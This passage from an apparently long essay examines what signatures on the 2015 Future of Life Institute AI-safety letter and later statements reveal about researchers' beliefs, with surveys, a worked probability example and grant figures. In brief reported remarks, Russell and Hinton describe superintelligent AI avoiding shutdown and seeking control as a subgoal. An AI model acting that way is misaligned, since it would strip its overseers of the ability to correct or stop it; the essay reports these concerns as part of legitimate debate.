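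Sandberg did report some agreement. In his experience, AI researchers and safety researchers "roughly want the same thing", and the bigger gap might be between people doing far-off theory and people doing applied work. His institute stood to gain from that impression. In July, the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that the institute would share a £1 million FLI grant with CSER. But Sandberg hardly formed his opinion for the money, and the sceptics had interests of their own. Bengio, for example, feared that alarming talk would put off investors.

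### The Luddite award

At the end of 2015, Russell and Tegmark had to explain what the worried researchers wanted because a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), had accused such people of opposing technology. ITIF gives an annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century.

The two sides had met on 30 June, when ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, held a panel on whether superintelligent computers were a threat. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, lists the other speakers as Russell, Soares and the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin. Russell warned that a superintelligent machine could avoid being shut down and that people might then lose control of it, according to CIO's *The Terminator question*. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence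 a threat?* quotes Soares as saying that "the call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI.'" He objected that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year went into making AI more capable, while very little time went into the rest of the problem.

Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be happening, according to ITIF's own account of the panel (ITIF, 2015).

On 21 December, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" who tout "an artificial intelligence apocalypse" for its Luddite Award, along with campaigners for a ban on killer robots and the state of Wyoming, among others. Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied three days later in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They wrote that the goal of the beneficial-AI movement was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation", and added that if Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Gates and Musk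 were all Luddites, the word had lost its meaning.

These signatories argued that safety research would help the field to continue, because a local failure of control, like the stock market's "Flash Crash", could damage public confidence and slow AI down. They also argued that the hardest questions might take decades to answer, so researchers should start on them even if nobody needed the answers for decades. In response to the fear that talk of danger would scare off funding, they said that investment in AI had grown during the two years in which the debate intensified. This last point is weaker than it looks, since investment might have grown even faster without the debate.

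Russell and Tegmark also relied on the signatures, writing that "thousands of AI researchers" had endorsed the agenda in two open letters, the second of them against autonomous weapons. Many signatories of the January letter weren't AI researchers. ITIF had complained about people predicting an apocalypse. The January letter didn't predict one, so its signatures were a better defence of safety research than of Musk's warnings. Russell and Tegmark did acknowledge that researchers disagreed, citing surveys in which estimates of when superhuman AI might arrive ranged from "never to not very far off".

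In January the alarmists won the public vote, with 27 per cent among ten nominees. ITIF's announcement of the result (2016) quoted Atkinson as saying that Musk and Hawking weren't personally Luddites, and that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in AI research, "including research to ensure that AI is safe". But remarks like "summoning the demon" bothered him because he thought they would scare policymakers and the public and erode support for the field.

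Russell and Tegmark read Atkinson's December report as calling long-term safety research unnecessary, which is hard to reconcile with what he had said in June. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant only modest precautions all along. Either way, his example makes it harder to treat support for safety research as a sign of concern about superintelligence, since he endorsed the research in June and also gave a prize for Luddism to the people most concerned.

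### What Bengio and Hinton said later

Two of the best-known signatories, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, became very worried about advanced AI much later than the 2015 letter. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on deep learning. Both spoke out in the spring of 2023. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes Bengio as saying that they had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other".

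In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that he used to think human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He also believed that human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current methods, which made it difficult to design safety mechanisms for it in advance. In 2019 he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* and understood "intellectually" the argument that humans could lose control of superhuman AI, but he continued his work, "somehow looking the other way".

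Yoshua Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, published by Mila, the institute he founded, quotes him as saying that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier.

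People who change their minds sometimes exaggerate how blind they used to be, but Bengio's account can be checked against a statement from the time. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* quotes an interview in Martin Ford's 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, in which Bengio said he wasn't concerned about runaway superintelligence. He called such scenarios "not realistic" and incompatible with how people were building AI. In the same answer he said it was fine for some people to study the question, which closely matches his 2023 essay: "I thought it was a good thing that some people studied AI safety".

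Bengio, a signatory, approved of safety research but left it to others and didn't expect to need it. He may well have felt the same in January 2015, when he was complaining about fear-mongering. He was harder on himself in his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, saying he had known some of the arguments from books and conversations but "didn't take it seriously" until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild.

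Hinton has said less about what he used to think. Fortune (2023) reported that when he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he regretted his life's work because bad actors could misuse it. In December 2024, however, he said he had no guilty regret, meaning regret for something he had known at the time to be wrong, and would do the same again in the same circumstances. But he expected superintelligence sooner than he once had, and he told reporters, "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier" (CKPG Today, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*, 2024).

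He didn't say how much earlier. He might have meant the 1980s, when he was doing the research that made him famous. If he meant any time before 2023, the remark is odd coming from someone who had signed a 2015 statement calling research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely". The most likely explanation is that signing hadn't required much thought.

Hinton later made nearly the same argument as the research document's section on long-term control. AI Impacts quotes him at a conference in May 2023, eight years after the document, explaining that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with almost any other goal. In 2025 he put the risk that AI would eventually take control at 10 to 20 per cent, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control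 from humans*. In an interview that December, published in Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said that people hadn't understood this danger very well when he left Google, and that it was what he had wanted to warn them about.

Neither man mentions the 2015 letter in any of these remarks. The omission is most telling in Bengio's essay, which traces how he came to think about AI's effects on society, including a declaration on responsible AI that he helped write in Montreal in 2017–18, Russell's book, ChatGPT and the 2023 letter. Perhaps he forgot the 2015 letter, since it was short and required nothing of him. Either way, it is hard to believe that signing it was a turning point in his thinking.

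In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year, because his research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. FLI helped fund LawZero, the non-profit he had set up to pursue that solution.

He has also suggested that some colleagues were more worried than they let on before the 2023 letter. In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, he said many people "didn't speak up for fear of being judged". If so, a researcher's silence after January 2015 doesn't prove indifference. But Bengio says he hadn't been very worried himself, and Hinton's wish that he had thought about safety earlier suggests that he hadn't been either.

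### The worried signatories' best reply

Soares and Musk could answer that the attached research document matters more than the mood at the San Juan conference. It discusses loss of control, machines that resist being shut down, and superintelligence by name. Its long-term section calls for research "beyond that mentioned in the previous sections", so a signatory couldn't treat this work as a by-product of making driverless cars reliable. The document also says that theoretical research on verification could be particularly useful if done "explicitly with very general and capable AI systems in mind", though no such systems existed in 2015.

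The Future of Life Institute's website lists prominent signatories with their affiliations, including five people from MIRI and five from the Future of Humanity Institute. A researcher who considered these people cranks could also have easily noticed them and declined to sign. Hundreds of academics were evidently willing to have their names appear alongside Yudkowsky's, and to sign a letter that called research on his subject potentially helpful.

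This is a strong argument that signatories accepted safety research for advanced AI as legitimate. It doesn't show that they were concerned themselves, as Bengio's case makes clear, and the drafters never said the signatories were. The drafters wrote that researchers' estimates of the probability of building such systems "vary widely", and people who disagree that much about whether the systems will ever exist can't share an estimate of how dangerous they are.

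## What a signature shows about its signer's beliefs

Musk and Selman both signed the letter, and each talked as if the other signatories mostly agreed with him. Musk took leading AI researchers to be backing his concern about AI safety, while Selman said that researchers like him weren't very worried about superintelligence. Worried and unworried researchers both had good reasons to sign, so we can't tell from the list of names which of them was closer to the truth.

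The signatures are still some evidence of what the signers believed. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a worried researcher was to sign than an unworried one.

### A worked example

In this invented example, 300 of 1,000 AI researchers worry that people will lose control of advanced AI. All 1,000 receive a mild letter like FLI's, and 90 per cent of the worried researchers and 75 per cent of the rest sign it. They also receive an explicit letter, which warns that advanced AI may escape human control and cause a catastrophe. This time 70 per cent of the worried researchers sign, since some find the letter too dramatic, and only 5 per cent of the others do.

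| | Mild letter | Explicit letter |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers who sign (out of 300) | 270 | 210 |
| Other researchers who sign (out of 700) | 525 | 35 |
| All signatures | 795 | 245 |
| Worried share of the signers | 34% | 86% |

A researcher picked at random has a 30 per cent chance of being worried. Learning that she signed the mild letter raises that chance to only 34 per cent, while learning that she signed the explicit letter raises it to 86 per cent.

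Let *w* be the share of researchers who are worried, *a* the chance that a worried researcher signs, and *b* the chance that any other researcher signs. The chance that a signer is worried is then *wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*). The ratio of *a* to *b* matters most. It is 1.2 for the mild letter and 14 for the explicit one. If the ratio is 1, the chance that a signer is worried equals *w*, so a signature gives no information about whether its signer is worried.

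San Juan was probably close to that last case. According to Tegmark, almost everyone at the conference signed, so we can learn very little from the signatures about which guests were worried.

The 75 per cent is the least certain number in the example. Soares could object that an unworried researcher would have hesitated to appear on a list with Yudkowsky, above a document about machines that resist being switched off. If only 30 per cent of the unworried signed for that reason, a signature on the mild letter would raise the chance that the signer was worried to 56 per cent, which is real evidence. Nobody recorded how many researchers saw the letter in 2015 and decided not to sign, so the true figure is unknown. But Selman, Etzioni and LeCun all signed while describing superintelligence as remote or unlikely, which suggests that the other names on the list didn't deter sceptics much.

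The mild letter also gets more than three times as many signatures. It is the better choice for organisers who want a long list, but it gives weaker evidence of what the signers believed.

### What researchers told surveys

Three surveys from the years around the letter asked people directly about their beliefs. Vincent Müller, Nick Bostrom, Oren Etzioni and Katja Grace, who ran them, are all on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories.

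Müller and Bostrom published their survey, which Alexander had cited, in 2014. They invited 549 people and received 170 replies. Those invited included people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI, members of the Greek AI society, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field, of whom 29 replied. The survey asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave even odds of this by 2040, and the median among the most-cited authors was 2050.

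Respondents also divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects of such machines on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average they gave the worst outcome 18 per cent. The most-cited authors gave it 8 per cent and gave "on balance bad" 13 per cent.

The most-cited authors are the group most like the researchers at the top of FLI's list, and their average estimate of 8 per cent is a high probability for an existential catastrophe. That average could come from all 29 of them saying 8 per cent, or from two who were certain of disaster and 27 who put it at about 1 per cent. In the second case, most signatures would come from people who were hardly worried.

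Etzioni wanted to ask more authoritative people, so in 2016 he polled the fellows of AAAI, whom the society recognizes as its most accomplished members. He asked them only when they thought superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would arrive, and 80 of the 193 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni counted anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he took 92.5 per cent of the respondents to agree with him. The headline in *MIT Technology Review*, which published the results, was that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

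Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Bostrom had written that he thought the experts' median dates were too early. By Etzioni's reasoning, neither Russell nor Bostrom considered superintelligent AI a threat. Dafoe and Russell added that by the same reasoning people should ignore climate change, and that an equally fair headline would have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

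They were right about the poll. One of the most worried people in the field had given the same answer as two-thirds of the fellows, so that answer doesn't show whether a researcher is worried.

They themselves used Müller and Bostrom's results more loosely. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance of an outcome that was "on balance bad" or extremely bad. That group had 29 replies, so more than half could be as few as 15 people, and "on balance bad" might mean mass unemployment, which many sceptics feared.

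Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was friendly. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he welcomed their agreement that claims about AI risk should rest on data. He wrote that the two sides differed on many details, "but time will tell." He didn't address the objection that his question was about dates.

Grace, Dafoe and their colleagues asked more useful questions in a 2016 survey, published in 2017. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented work in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who replied gave a median probability of 5 per cent to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction.

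The survey also included a passage in which Russell argues that a highly capable system with a badly specified objective may do great harm while pursuing it. This is close to the central argument of the research document. About 70 per cent of respondents thought the passage pointed to at least a moderately important problem, including 39 per cent who rated the problem higher than that. But 63 per cent said that working on it today was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8 per cent said it was more valuable.

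Thirty-nine per cent of researchers thought the problem very important, and 8 per cent wanted to put it ahead of other work. The worked example's figure of 30 per cent worried is a reasonable guess if being worried means the first, but much too high if it means the second.

These answers also fit a researcher who could sign the 2015 letter honestly and then do nothing about it. He thinks Russell has found a real problem but that it can wait. Judging by the survey, this position was common, perhaps the most common. It is also close to Selman's position in January 2015.

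Just under half of the respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and about four in ten thought the current priority was right. The survey's definition of safety research was broad and included near-term risks. So even the letter's request for expanded research had only lukewarm support in the wider field, whereas support in San Juan was nearly unanimous. However, only 21 per cent of the researchers replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so.

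### Later letters that were harder to sign

Some of the 2015 signatories later had to decide whether to sign blunter texts.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked laboratories in March 2023 to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It posed questions about propaganda, automated jobs and, in its words, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The Decoder's *Musk Wozniak Bengio business leaders and scientists call for AI pause* lists Bengio, Russell, Musk and Steve Wozniak among the early signatories.

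The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk* two months later. The statement is one sentence long and asks for no particular policy. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. By the end of the month, the statement had almost 65,000 signatures, according to FLI's newsletter. The signatories include Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak, along with Prince Harry and the broadcaster Glenn Beck (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*).

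The last of the four is *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement from employees of leading AI companies. They warned of a "real risk" that AI would advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown.

The table shows what eleven prominent signatories of the 2015 letter did.

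| 2015 signatory | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
| Bart Selman | ? | Yes | ? | Not eligible |
| Eric Horvitz | ? | Yes | ? | Not named |
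| Demis Hassabis | No | Yes | ? | Not named |
| Shane Legg | ? | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Mustafa Suleyman | ? | Yes | ? | Not named |
| Ilya Sutskever | ? | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Yann LeCun | No | No | ? | Not named |
| Elon Musk | Yes | ? | ? | Not named |

A question mark means that the best-publicised names don't show whether the person signed. "Not named" means that the person wasn't on the public list of names the day the July 2026 statement was released. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of that list, which had 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures. Legg and Sutskever aren't among the 867 but appear near the top of the official page's later list, so a name's absence on the first day is weak evidence that the person didn't sign.

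The extinction statement is the best test of the four, because signing it means accepting that the danger is serious without accepting a remedy. Nine of the first fifteen people on FLI's 2015 list signed it, as did at least 28 of all 86. Some of the 28, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, had been worried all along. But Selman and Horvitz, who had both played down the danger in 2015, also signed.

Their later signatures don't show that these people were secretly worried in 2015. AI systems improved enormously over the next eight years. Bengio signed all three of the later texts open to him, and he has described in detail how ChatGPT changed his mind. Someone who had only his signatures to go on might have thought he had been worried all along.

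The test works better in the other direction. LeCun signed in 2015, when he thought people should consider precautions against a distant danger. In 2023 he said publicly that he hadn't signed the pause letter and disagreed with its premise, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that he didn't sign the extinction statement either. If he didn't share the concern then, with far more capable systems to look at, he very probably didn't share it when he signed the milder 2015 letter.

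Suleyman is harder to classify. He called existential risk a distraction in June 2015, signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and by that September was again calling such talk a distraction. He may have thought the risk deserved attention from governments but was getting far too much from everyone else. He may also have signed because his peers were signing. In the worked example, 35 of the explicit letter's 245 signers aren't worried, and Suleyman is a reminder that such people exist.

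### Refusing a policy while sharing the concern

Hassabis refused to sign the pause letter, then signed the extinction statement two months later. He later explained the refusal to his biographer. A six-month moratorium wouldn't help, he said, because the whole world would have to stop, including China, but only the signatories would, and nobody would be able to monitor it. He also thought a long pause could make matters worse. Chips and data centres would keep improving, so when it ended, a lone programmer at home might have the computing power that only a few companies have today. He preferred a small number of leading companies whose heads knew one another.

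Hassabis worried about a race between AI developers and thought a pause would end in a worse one. Someone who thought AI was harmless would have no reason to make this argument. The argument also served his obvious interest, as head of a leading laboratory, in continuing its work.

He did sign the extinction statement, though he would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He thought that nobody knew how large the risk was or when it might arrive, but that it wasn't zero, and he wanted credible people to contradict claims that it was. So even signing a statement about extinction doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is. People who put the danger at 2 per cent and people who put it at 90 could both sign it.

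Yudkowsky turned down the pause letter for the opposite reason. According to *On the FLI Open Letter*, a roundup of reactions on LessWrong, he called it a step in the right direction and was glad people were signing, but he wouldn't sign because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down the development of the most advanced systems altogether. Sorting people only by whether they signed that letter would group Yudkowsky with LeCun.

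Hinton didn't sign it either. He told *The New York Times* that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left his job. He had left by the time of the extinction statement, and his name is first on it. People can leave their names off a letter because of their employer, not only because they disagree with it.

Adding a policy demand to a letter makes a refusal to sign weaker evidence of what someone believes. In the worked example, suppose the explicit letter also asks for a pause, and that only 40 per cent of the 300 worried researchers now sign, along with 5 per cent of the other 700. A signature is still informative, since 120 of the 155 signers, or 77 per cent, are worried. A refusal is much less informative, since 180 of the 845 people who don't sign, or 21 per cent, are worried, compared with 30 per cent of the whole group.

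The 2015 letter asked only for research and proposed no policy that a worried researcher could object to, so very few worried people can have had a reason to refuse to sign it. A refusal in 2015 is therefore somewhat better evidence that someone was not worried than a refusal in 2023, but nobody recorded the 2015 refusals.

### Why people signed the pause letter

People can also sign a letter without wanting what it asks for. The closest thing to a direct study of what a signature on an FLI letter means is *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper two MIT students wrote for a course on applying AI. The students interviewed early signatories of the pause letter about their motives and let them read and approve how the paper presented their opinions.

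In interviews or questionnaires, most of 37 signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development agreed with its spirit. But many neither expected a pause nor advocated one, and many weren't mainly concerned about existential risk. All 37 believed that companies were developing and releasing advanced systems too fast, with too little testing, and that this could be very dangerous.

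Some of them thought the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, some wanted regulators to act faster, and some wanted the public to understand more accurately what AI could do. All of them worried about how many jobs AI would displace and how quickly. They also worried about convincing falsehoods, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few large companies.

The 37 people who agreed to talk to the students are a small, self-selected sample of the tens of thousands who signed. The students were especially interested in experts without large public platforms, so the percentages could be quite different among famous signatories. The study does show that a substantial number of experts who signed a letter about pausing AI, which included a line about losing control of civilisation, did so mainly for other reasons.

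Tegmark, the pause letter's chief organiser, said in an interview six months later that he hadn't expected a pause either, and that his main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). So a signatory who treated the letter as a way to start a conversation was using it as Tegmark intended.

This applies even more strongly to the 2015 letter. If many people could sign a demand for a moratorium without wanting one, many could sign a request for research on "robust and beneficial" AI without thinking about superintelligence at all. The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-4 had given people in 2023 urgent new worries, and researchers in 2015 had fewer urgent worries.

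### The same trade in 2026

Of the later texts, the employees' statement of July 2026 is closest in method to the 2015 letter. It asks for preparation, which people can support whether or not they want to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". Nolan found the statement's language careful and slightly vague.

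The signatories' own comments vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down the race to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Their colleague Vie McCoy also signed but said, "I'm not in favor of stopping". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observed in a subheading that the signatories don't agree with each other.

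The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defended the vagueness in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that the drafters had made the best available tradeoff between how much the letter says and how many important people would sign it, since a more explicit text would have had fewer such signers. The worked example shows the same tradeoff, and FLI made a similar one in 2015.

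Soares, who had signed the 2015 letter enthusiastically, was much less pleased with this one. He complained about the phrase "address emerging risks". He thought a member of the public would take it to mean current problems with misbehaving models, while some signatories would mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose and defended it.

Soares's complaint applies equally to the 2015 letter's "potential pitfalls". In January 2015 a reader could take the pitfalls to mean biased mortgage software while a signatory meant human extinction. A signature on the 2026 statement shows more than one on its predecessor, because the main text describes a loss of control as a real risk. Anyone who signs it has accepted that much, whatever they want done about it. Sutskever, who signed both, wrote in his comment that the "problem statement is real" and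 that dealing with the power of future AI would take "unprecedented measures".

Somebody who signs anonymously can't be doing it to impress colleagues, so the 267 anonymous signatures may be better evidence of sincere belief than many of the prominent names on FLI's list from 2015.

Not signing is weak evidence of indifference. By one count, about 4 per cent of the employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the evening of the release, and many of the others had probably not had time to decide. Hassabis was not among the named signatories, but Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned him in her comment as one of the prominent leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

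### Agreement that may not have existed

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. Scott Alexander, who wrote an account of it, thought it was very good at creating common knowledge that everyone considered research on AI's goals valuable, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He joked that the programme gave guests an excuse for attending, since they could tell their friends they had gone to hear about lost jobs and biased algorithms and just happened to be there when superintelligence came up.

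If the agreement wasn't real, the conference created a shared belief in it rather than shared knowledge, since nobody can know something that is false. This can happen innocently. For example, when a speaker praises the research, some people clap because they are convinced, some out of politeness, and some because they have a grant in the area. Each of them hears the applause and concludes that everyone else is convinced.

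Alexander supported the cause and called the conference a success, so he had no motive to make the agreement sound hollow. But he was describing 2017, and San Juan differed in important ways. Long-term subjects, including superintelligence, filled about half of the formal programme there, rather than a single afternoon. Selman, a leading organiser, spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion alongside Bostrom and Musk, so guests could hear that he was not very worried. The guests also signed a text, which commits a person to more than clapping does.

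The remark applies only weakly to views on the value of research in 2015. The letter says that work on making AI robust and beneficial is important, the signatories said they thought so, and even the sceptics repeated it afterwards in interviews. That agreement was real but shallow, and publishing the list of signatories let everybody see it.

The remark applies much better to fear of advanced AI, and mostly to people who weren't at the conference. FLI's rules kept the arguments in San Juan private, so outsiders saw a list of famous names and heard other people explain it. They could conclude from Musk's explanation that the leaders of the field shared his fears, or from Selman's that hardly any of them did. The letter's wording contradicted neither belief, so both could spread at once.

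## Whether the meeting and the letter made the subject respectable

In the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Tegmark wrote that the institute had helped the beneficial-AI movement "go mainstream". The report also cites a Washington Post article that made the same claim about 2015.

A subject's reputation is hard to measure directly, but when a subject becomes safer to work on, researchers more often apply for money to study it, hold sessions on it at their main conferences, publish papers about it in their own journals and discuss it under their own names. All of these activities increased in 2015. The meeting and the letter deserve credit for an increase only if it came after them and a person, document or sum of money links it to them.

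### Musk's gift

Musk's $10 million was the largest change, and accounts differ on when he announced it. Conn places the announcement at the end of the conference, while the grant-maker Open Philanthropy places it "following the conference". In the public announcement, dated 15 January, Siegel quotes Musk as committing the money "today".

Musk first announced the gift to the guests on Sunday 4 January, but FLI's rules barred them from repeating it. He announced it publicly eleven days later, after the letter came out.

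The dates also affect how much credit the letter deserves for Musk's gift. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* said that "seeing that widespread agreement" among the signatories had moved Musk to donate. MIRI likewise attributed the gift to how quickly AI researchers were turning to the alignment problem. But by Tegmark's account, Musk had agreed to donate the previous December, before the conference. The conference has a better claim to credit than the letter, since Tegmark was preparing it when he persuaded Musk that a research programme was worth funding.

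### Three hundred applications

The Future of Life Institute asked researchers for first proposals of 300 to 1,000 words by 1 March. It received about 300 proposals, requesting roughly $100 million in total, and invited roughly the top quarter to submit full proposals, according to its *AI grant results* (2015). On 1 July it announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight.

Three hundred applications is a large number for a subject that academics had supposedly been afraid to work on, but a page or two took little effort to write, and applying carried almost no risk to anyone's reputation because FLI didn't publish the names of those it turned down. The winners are better evidence, because their names were public. They included Dietterich and Rossi, the presidents of the field's two big professional bodies, and Manuela Veloso, a past president of AAAI. All three praised the programme in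 FLI's press release, where Rossi said that it "fills a gap in the overall scenario of international funding programs".

FLI has given the grant total as about $7 million, as $7.1 million and, on its current page for the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, as $6.5 million. The individual awards in its annual report add up to $6,704,830. About 60 per cent of that went to technical projects, in line with the promise in CSER's announcement (2015) that technical research would get the majority.

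The grants were a lot of money for this field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gives MIRI's 2014 revenue as $1,237,557 and the Future of Humanity Institute's annual budget as about $1 million. Spread over three years, the grants come to about $2.2 million a year, roughly equal to those two figures combined.

At least 13 of the 37 winners appear in the group photograph from San Juan, among them Bostrom, Dietterich, Rossi, Russell and Selman. Together the 13 received about $3.3 million, about half of the total, and three of them had sat on the conference's organising committee, so FLI was partly funding people it already knew. Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the final review meeting, thought the panel had judged the proposals on quality and had favoured neither mainstream academics nor established safety researchers. As a co-funder,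 Open Philanthropy had some interest in a good result, though it was frank about other faults in the process.

### Why Open Philanthropy joined in

FLI could spend no more than $6 million of Musk's money in this first round, and had to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. The yearly schedule meant that FLI could hardly fund any short projects without leaving some of its budget unspent, because a one-year project used part of the first year's money but none of the second or third year's.

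Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the head of Anthropic. They concluded that FLI would have to reject promising work, and around May told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After the review meeting in late June, they settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel ranked among the strongest.

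Open Philanthropy cared about more than the extra projects. It described the competition as the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and it wanted the academics who applied to feel that applying had been worth their time, because talented people whose good proposals failed might give up on the subject. It was deliberately spending money to make the subject respectable, or at least trying not to waste what the conference had produced.

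### How much of the money was for long-term work

A grant counts as long-term here if its title, its published summary or the grantee's own announcement discusses AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of tasks, not just one such as chess. Three grants, two of them for teaching reasoning skills, are unclassified because their titles don't indicate either category. The rest are near-term.

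| | Grants | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 11 | $2,768,457 | 41% |
| Near-term | 23 | $3,602,319 | 54% |
| Unclassified | 3 | $334,054 | 5% |

A single award of $1.5 million, for a research centre under Bostrom, made up more than half of the money for long-term projects. The University of Oxford described the centre's purpose as work on "the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human" machines. Excluding that award, long-term projects received only 19 per cent of the total.

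The boundary between near-term and long-term projects is also blurry. Russell's $342,727 project on learning human preferences counts as long-term because its summary discusses AI that reasons better than people, but much of the work would apply to ordinary systems. Moving it to the near-term group lowers the long-term share to 36 per cent. However, five of the near-term projects could easily count as long-term. Three were about teaching machines human values or moral judgement, one about human oversight of increasingly capable systems, and one about tax policy on the way to a fully automated economy. Moving all five raises the long-term share to half.

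By any of these counts, the programme had much the same mixture of topics as the research document. The following three recipients, for example, did not have to say anything about superintelligence. Roff received $136,918 to study human control over autonomous weapons, and Michael Wellman of Michigan received $200,000 to study how trading algorithms could destabilise financial markets. Daniel Weld, who had warned about unsafe software agents with Etzioni in 1994, received $200,000 to build planning systems that can recognise harmful side effects.

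Some of the long-term grants went to researchers who disagreed with each other. MIRI received $250,000 to look for mathematical foundations for well-behaved powerful AI. Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, wrote in his summary that such proofs rest on unrealistic assumptions and end up "not proving much at all". He received $196,650 to test instead how a learning machine behaves under pressure as it gains experience. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford received $119,670 to model whether safety researchers should work on near or distant problems, the question the letter had left open.

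Selman received $24,950 to examine his own objection to the intelligence explosion. He planned to use complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to predict whether machines could reach superhuman thinking and how fast. The grant was one of the smallest, but it helps to explain how the sceptics could take part, because it shows that FLI was willing to fund research into whether its own fears were technically possible.

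The long-term awards alone come to about $0.9 million a year over three years, a more modest increase for the field of about 40 per cent on top of what MIRI and Bostrom's institute already had. Much of the money went to those two institutes.

### Conferences and journals

The Future of Life Institute's annual report lists AAAI's first International Workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society among the results of the conference, the open letters and the grants, and dates it to spring 2015. Conn places it at the AAAI conference in January. If she is right, it took place within four weeks of the San Juan meeting and five months before the institute awarded any grants. Its organiser, Toby Walsh, could hardly have come up with the idea, invited papers and filled a programme in four weeks, so he had almost certainly planned it in 2014.

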